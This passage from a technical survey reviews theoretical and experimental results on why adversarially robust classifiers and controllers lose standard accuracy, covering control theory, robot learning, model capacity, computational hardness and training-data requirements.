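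This conflict arises because the designer doesn't know the noise variance. A designer who knew it was 5 would retune the filter. The conflict also depends on imperfect measurements. When the controller sees the whole state, *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (2026) proves that the H2-optimal controller is at least as good as any other stabilising controller of the same form, whatever the noise covariance. In the one-number system, for example, noise with five times the variance multiplies every controller's cost by five and leaves their ranking unchanged. The adversary of Lee and colleagues can still hurt the LQR because, unlike independent noise, its pushes depend on the state and build on one another.

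Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a controller that has noisy measurements and only a sample of past disturbances. It is designed to guard against every noise distribution within a given distance of that sample. Compared with a controller designed for the true distribution, its extra control cost grows at most linearly with that distance when the distance is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger.

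More data allows a smaller distance and so a smaller performance loss, but the guarantee may require an enormous sample. The required sample size grows as (1/ε)^d, where ε is the tolerated performance loss and d is the total number of noise variables over the whole run. With one state variable, one measurement and five time steps, d is 10, so halving ε multiplies the required sample size by about 1,000.

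### What depends on linear dynamics

Some of this should hold for classifiers too. The designer of the one-number controller knows the system perfectly, so the conflict can exist even when data isn't scarce, as it does for the overlapping bell curves in the previous section. A small amount of robustness should also reduce ordinary performance only slightly wherever that performance changes smoothly around its best point.

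The conflict depends a good deal on the quadratic cost. Every push on the state changes the cost, and in the one-number system any finite penalty on the adversary changes the best gain. A perturbation of an image adds no error until it changes the label, so a classifier can have both perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy when the classes are well separated. The one-number system has no equivalent case. The results from control are therefore good evidence that such conflicts arise naturally, but weak evidence that classifying photographs must involve one.

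A disturbance to the state moves the system, so the controller should respond to it, whereas a classifier should ignore an adversarial perturbation to its input. Tampering with a sensor is closer to the classifier's case, because an estimator that amplifies a faint signal resembles a network that relies on faint patterns in the pixels.

The formulas apply only to linear dynamics. They give the worst disturbance directly, while an attacker has to search for a deep network's worst perturbation. Deep networks also have no established counterpart of the gramian that an engineer could use to predict, before training, how much accuracy a network would lose by being made robust.

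### Robots that learn from examples

Experiments on learned robot controllers test the trade-off in a setting where these formulas do not apply. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns laser distance readings into movements.

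After ordinary training, an attack could make the laser network output "forward" when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. Lechner and colleagues trained other versions with a guarantee against driving forward when a reading showed something within 20 centimetres. Stricter levels of the guarantee covered more combinations of readings. The researchers then drove the physical robot through seven standard situations, such as a narrow hallway.

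| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Situations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

A loss of eight points in accuracy made the robot fail two of the seven situations, because a controller's mistakes affect what it has to deal with next. The gesture network misread 2 gestures after ordinary training, 2 after adversarial training with a budget of one brightness step, and 18 with a budget of two. That last result may be unusually bad, since only the last few layers of the network were retrained. Under attack, it classified only 32.5% of even its training images correctly.

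*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* tested 456 models to see whether newer methods had changed the trade-off. In a driving simulator, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None drove safely after adversarial training with the larger perturbation budgets. Adversarial training also made driving worse in conditions missing from the training data, especially autumn.

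Ordinary changes in conditions may be a more urgent problem for robots than adversarial perturbations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Modest changes to, for example, the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* concludes that the harm to ordinary performance still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving results count against adversarial training, at least where attacks are rare. The gesture results are more mixed. The table compares three sizes of vision transformer after ordinary training and after adversarial training with a budget of eight brightness steps. The adversarial training also perturbed the network's weights, which tends to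 help robust networks generalise.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 94.1% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 82.3% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 85.9% | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The robust accuracies are probably too high, because they come from a simple repeated gradient-sign attack. They also come from different images than the standard accuracies, which is how one robust accuracy can exceed the corresponding standard accuracy. The largest network's three-point gain in standard accuracy is within the variation between training runs, and the network remains five points behind the small network with ordinary training. Still, adversarial training lowered the smallest network's standard accuracy by 27 points and did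 not lower the largest network's, as one would expect if the smaller networks were too simple to be both accurate and robust.

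## The view that the models are too simple

A small network can represent fewer functions than a large one. An accurate and robust classifier might therefore exist for a dataset even though the networks being trained cannot represent it. The trade-off would then come from the models rather than the data.

### A task that defeats only linear classifiers

Nakkiran (2019) constructed a problem of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 0.5.

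Suppose there are 10,000 features and a linear classifier takes the sign of their sum. When y is +1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. The adversary can lower the sum by 5,000, which makes the classifier wrong on almost every input.

Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding removes the weakness. The adversary can lower a feature from +1 only to 0.5, which rounds back to +1, so standard and robust accuracy are both 97.7%. Unlike the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, these data do not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But rounding is not linear, and a linear classifier can become more robust only by using fewer features.

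| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 feature | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear, 3 features | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Linear, 101 features | 58.0% | Below 0.001% |
| Linear, all 10,000 features | 97.7% | Practically 0% |
| Rounding first, all 10,000 features | 97.7% | 97.7% |

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

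where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of features. Robust accuracy is therefore at most (standard error)^γ, which shrinks to zero as the standard error does.

The proof compares a classifier's standard error with its probability of withstanding the attack. A classifier that uses k features is wrong whenever all k point the wrong way, so its standard error is at least 0.49ᵏ. It withstands the attack only if the average of y·xᵢ over those features exceeds 0.5. The expected value of that average is only 0.02, so the probability is at most about e^(−0.115k). Both quantities shrink exponentially with k, and γ = 0.16 satisfies the inequality. The bound is loose, since it permits a robust accuracy of up to 55% for the classifier with 10,000 features. For linear classifiers with other weights, Nakkiran proved only that robust error stays above some fixed positive level.

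A deep network can easily learn to round, so Nakkiran gave a harder example. Each input consists of n random bits, z, and one extra number. The label is g(z), where g is a function that no fast algorithm can predict better than chance. The extra number is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number without error, but an adversary can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z). If g is a random function, this in effect requires a table of 2ⁿ answers, about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

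Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a particular size would have the same effect. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs without fragile cues is too hard for current networks.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A more general result concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest change in its output per unit of ℓ2 distance moved by its input. If this constant is small, small perturbations have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with p parameters that fit n noisy examples, each a list of d numbers. If a model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, then with high probability

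Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd/p)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the noise. Inputs are scaled to a length of about 1.

The CIFAR-10 training set has n = 50,000 images of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. By the usual rule of one parameter per equation, about 50,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least about √3,072, or 55. This lower bound falls to about 10 with 1.5 million parameters and reaches 1 only at about 150 million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as fitting them without regard to smoothness.

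The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1, leaving out constants:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. In many high-dimensional distributions, a slowly changing function is nearly constant over almost all inputs. Either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 therefore have a total probability of at most e^(−d/L²).
2. Both labels are common in the training set, so the probability that this function fits all n examples is at most e^(−nd/L²).
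3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most e^(p − nd/L²).
4. This is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

About nd parameters are also enough to fit n training examples of dimension d smoothly. A function can store all the examples and place a smooth bump at each one. Each bump is as high as its example's label and falls to zero before it reaches any other example. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 × 3,073 stored numbers, since each of the 50,000 training images has 3,072 pixel values and one label.

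The same construction shows why the law concerns smoothness rather than accuracy. In the distributions Bubeck and Sellke consider, a new input is almost always far from every stored example, so the function outputs zero and has learned nothing useful. The law relates the fit on training data to the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026) have begun to work on this problem in *Does Order Matter*.

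The Lipschitz constant of a network's scores is also a poor measure of how robust its labels are, because dividing every score by 100 lowers the constant without changing any label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoided this problem by using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that a classifier that fits noisy data with about n parameters must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

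### What the law assumes

The law applies only if the labels are noisy and the model is trained until it fits the noise. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% standard accuracy, so the dataset's labels cannot be very noisy. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the task as noise, but this is an interpretation and not part of the theorem.

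Another assumption is that the weights are not enormous. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed this assumption for a large family of two-layer networks, but it is necessary for three-layer networks.

The 150 million figure depends most on the assumption of isoperimetry, the property used in step 1. Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied distributions with heavier tails and found that the same law holds while the number of parameters is not too large compared with n. Beyond that point the guaranteed bound weakens to about n√d/p, and for some distributions this weaker bound cannot be improved. CIFAR-10 would then require about 2.8 million parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022)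 assumes only that the inputs are bounded and gives a bound of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and therefore no real constraint.

Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, so the relevant d may be much smaller than 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this estimate highly speculative. Existing robust models had at most about a billion at the time. The estimate assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands, but the usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, and one estimate they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40. Those figures give only about 50 million parameters, which many existing networks exceed. The law is therefore good evidence that robustness can require larger models, but it does not establish that current image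 models are too small.

### Classifiers of unlimited complexity

If the trade-off arises because models are too simple, a classifier that can take any shape should lose little accuracy by becoming robust. For this case, a theorem by Morris and colleagues bounds the Hausdorff distance between the robust classifier and the Bayes classifier. The bound is of order √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and of order ε if that boundary is smooth. Cutting the budget to a quarter halves the first bound and quarters the second.

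This distance is the largest gap between the two classifiers within a bounded region, so the theorem does not bound error rates. The accuracy lost depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how strongly their labels favour one class. A narrow strip could contain most of the data, and a distant region that the robust classifier gets wrong might contain almost none. The theorem also sets no minimum for robust accuracy. Accuracy and robustness still conflict in the earlier example with 90% positives, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, so unlimited complexity limits how far the boundary moves without removing every conflict.

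The bound may also be too weak to be useful for images. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10, d × ε is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Two images can be at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

With finite data, the proof by Morris and colleagues requires enough examples to cover the whole region finely. The number grows roughly as ε^(−3d/2) for boundaries with corners and slightly faster than ε^(−2d) for smooth ones. With ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples respectively. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, even the smaller number has more than 6,900 digits. A completely unrestricted classifier might need this much data, although the proof shows only that it is sufficient.

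### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

A class of models can contain a robust classifier that no practical algorithm finds. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. A learner can test every candidate on the examples and keep the best. Doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number to the examples needed, but it doubles the work, so the search can take exponential time.

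They also constructed a task on which a large family of algorithms faces this difficulty. A simple linear classifier can learn the task, but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. However, any algorithm that uses only averages over the data, including the usual forms of gradient descent, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to find it.

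*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, the first bit of each input gives the label. The remaining bits are truly random for one class, and for the other they come from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Learning without an adversary is easy because the first bit is enough. Once an adversary changes that bit, a classifier has to tell real randomness from the generator's output. The key makes this possible, but no efficient learner can work out the key from examples.

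Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the efficient robust classifier for this task tolerates only a small, fixed number of changed bits. By adding error-correcting codes, they built tasks whose robust classifiers tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits but are still infeasible to learn. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently.

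They also proved that, conversely, any task with an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn would yield a one-way function, a basic tool of cryptography that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Such tasks therefore seem unlikely in practice, since it would be surprising if sorting photographs produced a one-way function. The converse is limited, however, because it counts a task as hard only if one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner.

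*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm for normally distributed data that finds a robust classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in a broad class of robust classifiers. When the perturbation budget is small enough, the algorithm takes about as long as the best known method without robustness. Neither method is practical, because the running time is d raised to a power of order 1/(error tolerance)². A tolerance of 0.1 gives an exponent of around 100.

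Sometimes a learner also has to output a more complex function than the robust classifier it seeks. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) cites a very simple class of functions that no learner can learn robustly if its output must belong to the class. The paper's own method trains many members of the class on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, which can lie outside the class. This method works for every class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, but may need a lot of computation.

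### Networks that can fit random labels

The main objection to the view that the models are too simple is that modern networks are extremely flexible. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment that replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels perfectly with unchanged training settings, although their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from such results that these networks do not form a simple class of functions.

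Fitting labels robustly can require a larger network than just fitting them. A suitably designed network can memorise N examples with on the order of √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it need not be robust. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the perturbation budget as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. When N is larger than the input dimension d, some datasets require at least ρ²d units in the first layer for robust memorisation. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units and about 2.4 million weights in the first layer.

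Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, while robust accuracy on new images stays far lower. A lack of capacity to fit the training data therefore cannot explain the low robust accuracy on new images.

Capacity could still limit performance on new images. Li and colleagues proved that for some pairs of classes, even ones that a linear classifier separates perfectly, a network must be exponentially large in d to achieve low robust error on new data. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in k instead. These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether photographs resemble them.

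More parameters do not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work that found random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, to be non-robust at every size. Another type of model in the same work became robust at about nd parameters. Nakkiran also acknowledges that the usual training methods may find only simple functions, even when the network could represent a more complex and robust one. A larger network would then help only if training also led it to a different function.

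## The view that there is too little training data

An accurate and robust classifier might exist, and a network might be able to represent it, but there might be too few training examples to identify it. If so, more examples should reduce the drop in standard accuracy. If instead the data make a trade-off unavoidable, the drop would remain even with unlimited data.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

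Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, in d dimensions. An input x with label y equals yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner has to estimate the vector θ, which has length √d. A simple estimate is the average of yx over the training examples. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with this estimate.

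Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The classes overlap heavily in any one coordinate, but all the coordinates together separate them almost perfectly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the accuracies are:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | Practically 100% | About 29% |
| 10 | Practically 100% | Above 99% |

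With one training example, each weight has an error of about 5 around a true value of 1. These errors mostly cancel on unaltered inputs, and a positive input scores 10,000 on average. But an adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors raise the average absolute weight to about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,300. With ten examples, the average absolute weight is about 1.5, and the attack lowers the score by only about 7,500.

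If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), with a small enough constant, one example is still enough for 99% standard accuracy in any dimension. For budgets ε between roughly d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method has an expected robust accuracy much above the 50% achieved by always giving the same answer. For the same budget, a hundred times as many dimensions therefore requires roughly ten times as many examples.

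The proof of the lower limit assumes that θ itself comes from a normal distribution:

1. After seeing the examples, the learner's best guess for θ is a shrunken version of their average, z.
2. Given what the learner knows, a new positive input is normally distributed around z, and a new negative one around −z with the same spread.
3. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones.
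4. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.

The adversary needs only the training set for this attack, and the same perturbation works against every learning method. Scarce data may therefore be another reason perturbations transfer between models.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, rounding removes the perturbation, as in Nakkiran's first example, and one training example is again enough for both standard and robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar contrast in real images. A fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

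They also trained networks on different amounts of data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%.

These results help explain low robust accuracy, but not why robust training lowers standard accuracy. In the worked example, the same weights are best for both kinds of accuracy, so aiming for robustness does not lower standard accuracy.

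### Correct extra data that raise the standard error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, identified one way scarce data can cause this loss of accuracy. They studied linear regression without noise, where the true function has zero standard error and zero robust error, so neither the distribution nor the class of models forces a trade-off. The training set is too small to determine every parameter, so the learner relies on an inductive bias, choosing the parameters with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that fit the data.

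Take three parameters with true values (1, 0, 1), and a single training input (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1.

1. Ordinary training sets the third parameter to 1. The data give no information about the other two, so the smallest norm sets them to 0.
2. Robust training adds a perturbed input, (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1, so the label is right.
3. The first two parameters must now add up to 1. The smallest norm divides this equally, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).
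4. Suppose new inputs average zero and have uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The standard error is the squared error of each parameter times the variance of its coordinate.

Ordinary training has a standard error of 1² × 1 + 0² × 10 = 1, while robust training has one of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75.

The added example moved the first parameter closer to its true value but made the second, which had been correct by chance, wrong. An error in the second parameter adds ten times as much to the standard error as an equal error in the first. With these true values, the standard error rises whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

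Raghunathan and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Take the part of the true parameter vector that the original data leave undetermined, and split it into v, which the extra data reveal, and w, which remains unknown. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then

standard error before − standard error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second can be negative, because fitting v may increase the loss from the errors that remain in w. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5) and w is (0.5, −0.5) in the first two directions. The terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and their sum of −1.75 matches the rise in error from 1 to 2.75.

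Extra data cannot raise the standard error if any of these conditions holds:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In the example, the standard error would then fall from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and extra data together determine every parameter, so w is zero. Adding the input (1, −1, 0) with its correct target of 1 would do this in the example and remove the error entirely.
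- The extra data consist of one point that is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, this would be a point along one of the coordinate axes.

Under the first condition, the norm the learner minimises weights the parameters exactly as the standard error does. The harm therefore comes from a mismatch between the inductive bias and the distribution of the inputs, and this mismatch has an effect only when there is too little data.

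A curve-fitting example shows how this might happen in a more flexible model. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits the smoothest curve through a few points. Ordinary training gives a nearly straight line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Robust training adds points on either side of each training point at the same height. This flattens the curve around the training points, but makes it bend so much that it strays far from the staircase where data are rare. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that any large rise in standard error requires a true function considerably more complex, as measured by its norm, than the one ordinary training finds.

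The theorem covers only linear predictors with a known norm, and nobody can write down the inductive bias of a deep network in this form. The example's perturbation is also larger than the input itself. The prediction that the harm to accuracy should shrink as the training set grows still carries over, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed such a decline on CIFAR-10. They also proved that robust self-training, an existing method that uses unlabelled inputs, avoids the harm in their regression setting if the supply of those inputs is unlimited.

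### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows only with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks on which it grows exponentially. For any training-set size n, they proved that there is a family of two-class tasks with three properties:

- Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
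- A simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every task.
- Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and the possible training sets.

Each input has d features, where d is log₂ n rounded up, plus 7. The first d − 1 features are independent and equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, so they form a corner of a hypercube. Each task has its own function φ, which assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every corner. The last feature is the corner's label multiplied by a small number δ.

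An ordinary classifier only has to read the sign of the last feature. A robust one can round the first d − 1 features and look up φ, which works against any perturbation smaller than 1. The difficulty is in learning φ:

1. The adversary sets the last feature to zero, which takes a change of only δ.
2. The classifier must now work out the label from the corner alone.
3. The family contains every possible φ. The labels of the corners in the training set therefore say nothing about the labels of the others, and on an unseen corner any method is right half the time on average.
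4. The training set covers at most a share n/2^(d−1) of the corners, which is never more than 1/64. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/128, or 50.8%.

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23. The hypercube has about 4.2 million corners, and the training set gives the labels of at most 1.2% of them. In Nakkiran's similar construction, the robust classifier is too complex to represent. Here, a table with 4.2 million entries can represent it, and modern networks have more than enough capacity for such a table, so the only obstacle is the missing data.

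The theorem is less worrying for photographs because it averages over every possible labelling, including those with no pattern, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias could exploit such regularities and need far fewer examples.

Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are enough if the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space and some classifier is perfectly robust to an ℓ∞ budget of δ. Giving each input the label of its nearest training example then yields 99% robust accuracy at half that budget, once there are 37 × (1/δ)^d examples, with 1/δ rounded up. To reach that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the number of examples required has about 3,700 digits. Prach and Lampert estimated that the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is only about 28, but they calculated that it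 would still take at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest training image within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

### Training-set size and low-variance directions

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test whether real data behave similarly. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. This property gives a certificate for each prediction, so the robust accuracies below are guaranteed lower bounds. The ℓ2 budget was 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of RobustBench's.

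On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The experiments used proportionally more passes over smaller training sets to keep computation constant. On CIFAR-100, accuracy started near chance and barely rose at first, while on MNIST it leveled off at a high level. Increasing computation on a fixed training set helped much less than adding data.

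The trend continued with generated images, but the gains eventually diminished when the network stayed the same size. Prach and Lampert cite another group's result of 78.1% with a million generated images and a carefully designed training method. A gain of five points per doubling, starting from 62% with the original 50,000 images, would have given about 84%. Generated images may be less informative than real ones, so the shortfall does not show that data was no longer the limit.

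In a further experiment, Prach and Lampert looked for a counterpart of the hypercube's last feature, a weak signal that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can erase. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are 3,072 perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then projected the images onto some of these components and trained both kinds of network on the result.

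| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | Robust network, certified accuracy on training images | Robust network, certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly using components with only 2% of the variance. Even with just the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust network can make almost no use of these components because the perturbation budget is large compared with the variation along them.

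The first 16 components have the opposite problem. Without data augmentation, a robust network fitted 97% of the training images from these components alone, but it generalized poorly to new images. The images in the fourth row of the table match the hypercube most closely, with strong features that are hard to learn from and weak features that are easy to erase. An ordinary network reached 86% on these images and a robust one only 35%.

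The experiment is good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains useful signals that robust classifiers cannot use. It does not show that high standard accuracy depends on these signals, since the first 512 components alone gave 91% accuracy. It also does not show that more data would replace them, because the results in the table would also fit a distribution like that of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features carry information that the strong ones lack.

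Two other experiments count against the view that the models are too simple. Without augmentation, the robust networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, and a fully connected one did so even with a budget of 1, but both did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert point out that larger training sets might still need larger networks. They also trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One gave 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified robustness, and the other gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified robustness. The architecture could therefore achieve either high standard accuracy or substantial robustness, but no setting they tried was good for both.

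### Fitting noisy data exactly

A learner can also lose robustness by fitting its finite data too closely. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies targets that equal a smooth function plus random noise. Earlier work had shown that a suitable method can fit every noisy training point exactly and still reduce standard error at the best possible rate as the data grow. Peng and Yang proved that methods that fit every point can no longer achieve the best possible rate once an adversary can move the input, unless the adversary's budget is extremely small.

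A curve that fits a training point exactly is wrong there by the full amount of the noise in that point's label. These errors can be confined to regions so small that a new input almost never lands in one, but an adversary can move the input to the worst training point within reach. If 300 training points are spaced evenly along a line of length 4 and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.05, about 7.5 training points are within reach of a typical input. With 80 training points, only about 2 are. More data therefore gives the adversary more errors to choose from, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

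Their simulations show both effects. With 80 training points and no adversary, a method that fits the data exactly had a median error of 0.093, compared with 0.072 for one that smooths over the noise. An adversary with a budget of 0.05 raised the errors to 0.827 and 0.158. For a different curve and a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the exact method's error from 1.233 to 2.246 but lowered the smoothing method's from 0.191 to 0.121.

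They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its standard error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Stopping training early would have avoided most of the increase in error without any new data.

Peng and Yang suggest that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks lack robustness, but their bound is too weak to establish this for images. The damage it guarantees depends on how many training points lie within the perturbation budget of a typical input. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over as few as 28 dimensions, that number would be practically zero at a budget of 8/255. A network that fits a wrong label may still distort its predictions over a much wider region. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that fitting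 wrong labels can severely harm robustness while leaving test accuracy intact, so an attacker could weaken a model without being noticed by adding wrong labels to its training data. For linear regression, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that adversarial risk can explode in this way even when the true model is robust.

### Tasks where robustness needs little extra data

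Robustness does not always require more examples. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) considered classes that a linear classifier can separate with perfect robust accuracy. If the classes are only just far enough apart to allow this, there are distributions on which every method has a robust error of at least order d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. On the same distributions, an ordinary method has an error of order 1/n on unperturbed examples. If the classes are further apart than robustness requires, by an extra margin γ, the robust error can also fall as 1/n, regardless of the number of dimensions. It is then of order D²/(γ²n), where D is the diameter of the data.

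Hanneke and Shaeiri proved a more general result that seems at first to contradict this view. For any class of functions with finite VC dimension and any set of allowed perturbations, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved this for the case where the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

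These theorems compare ordinary and robust learning, each on its hardest distributions, while Schmidt and colleagues, and Prach and Lampert, chose distributions on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. In the 23-feature example, a class that contains every labelling of the corners has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million. If the last feature did not reveal the label, learning this class would take millions of examples even without an adversary. Robust learning needs many more examples there because the attack removes a shortcut, so the number of extra examples needed for photographs depends on how much ordinary networks rely on such shortcuts.

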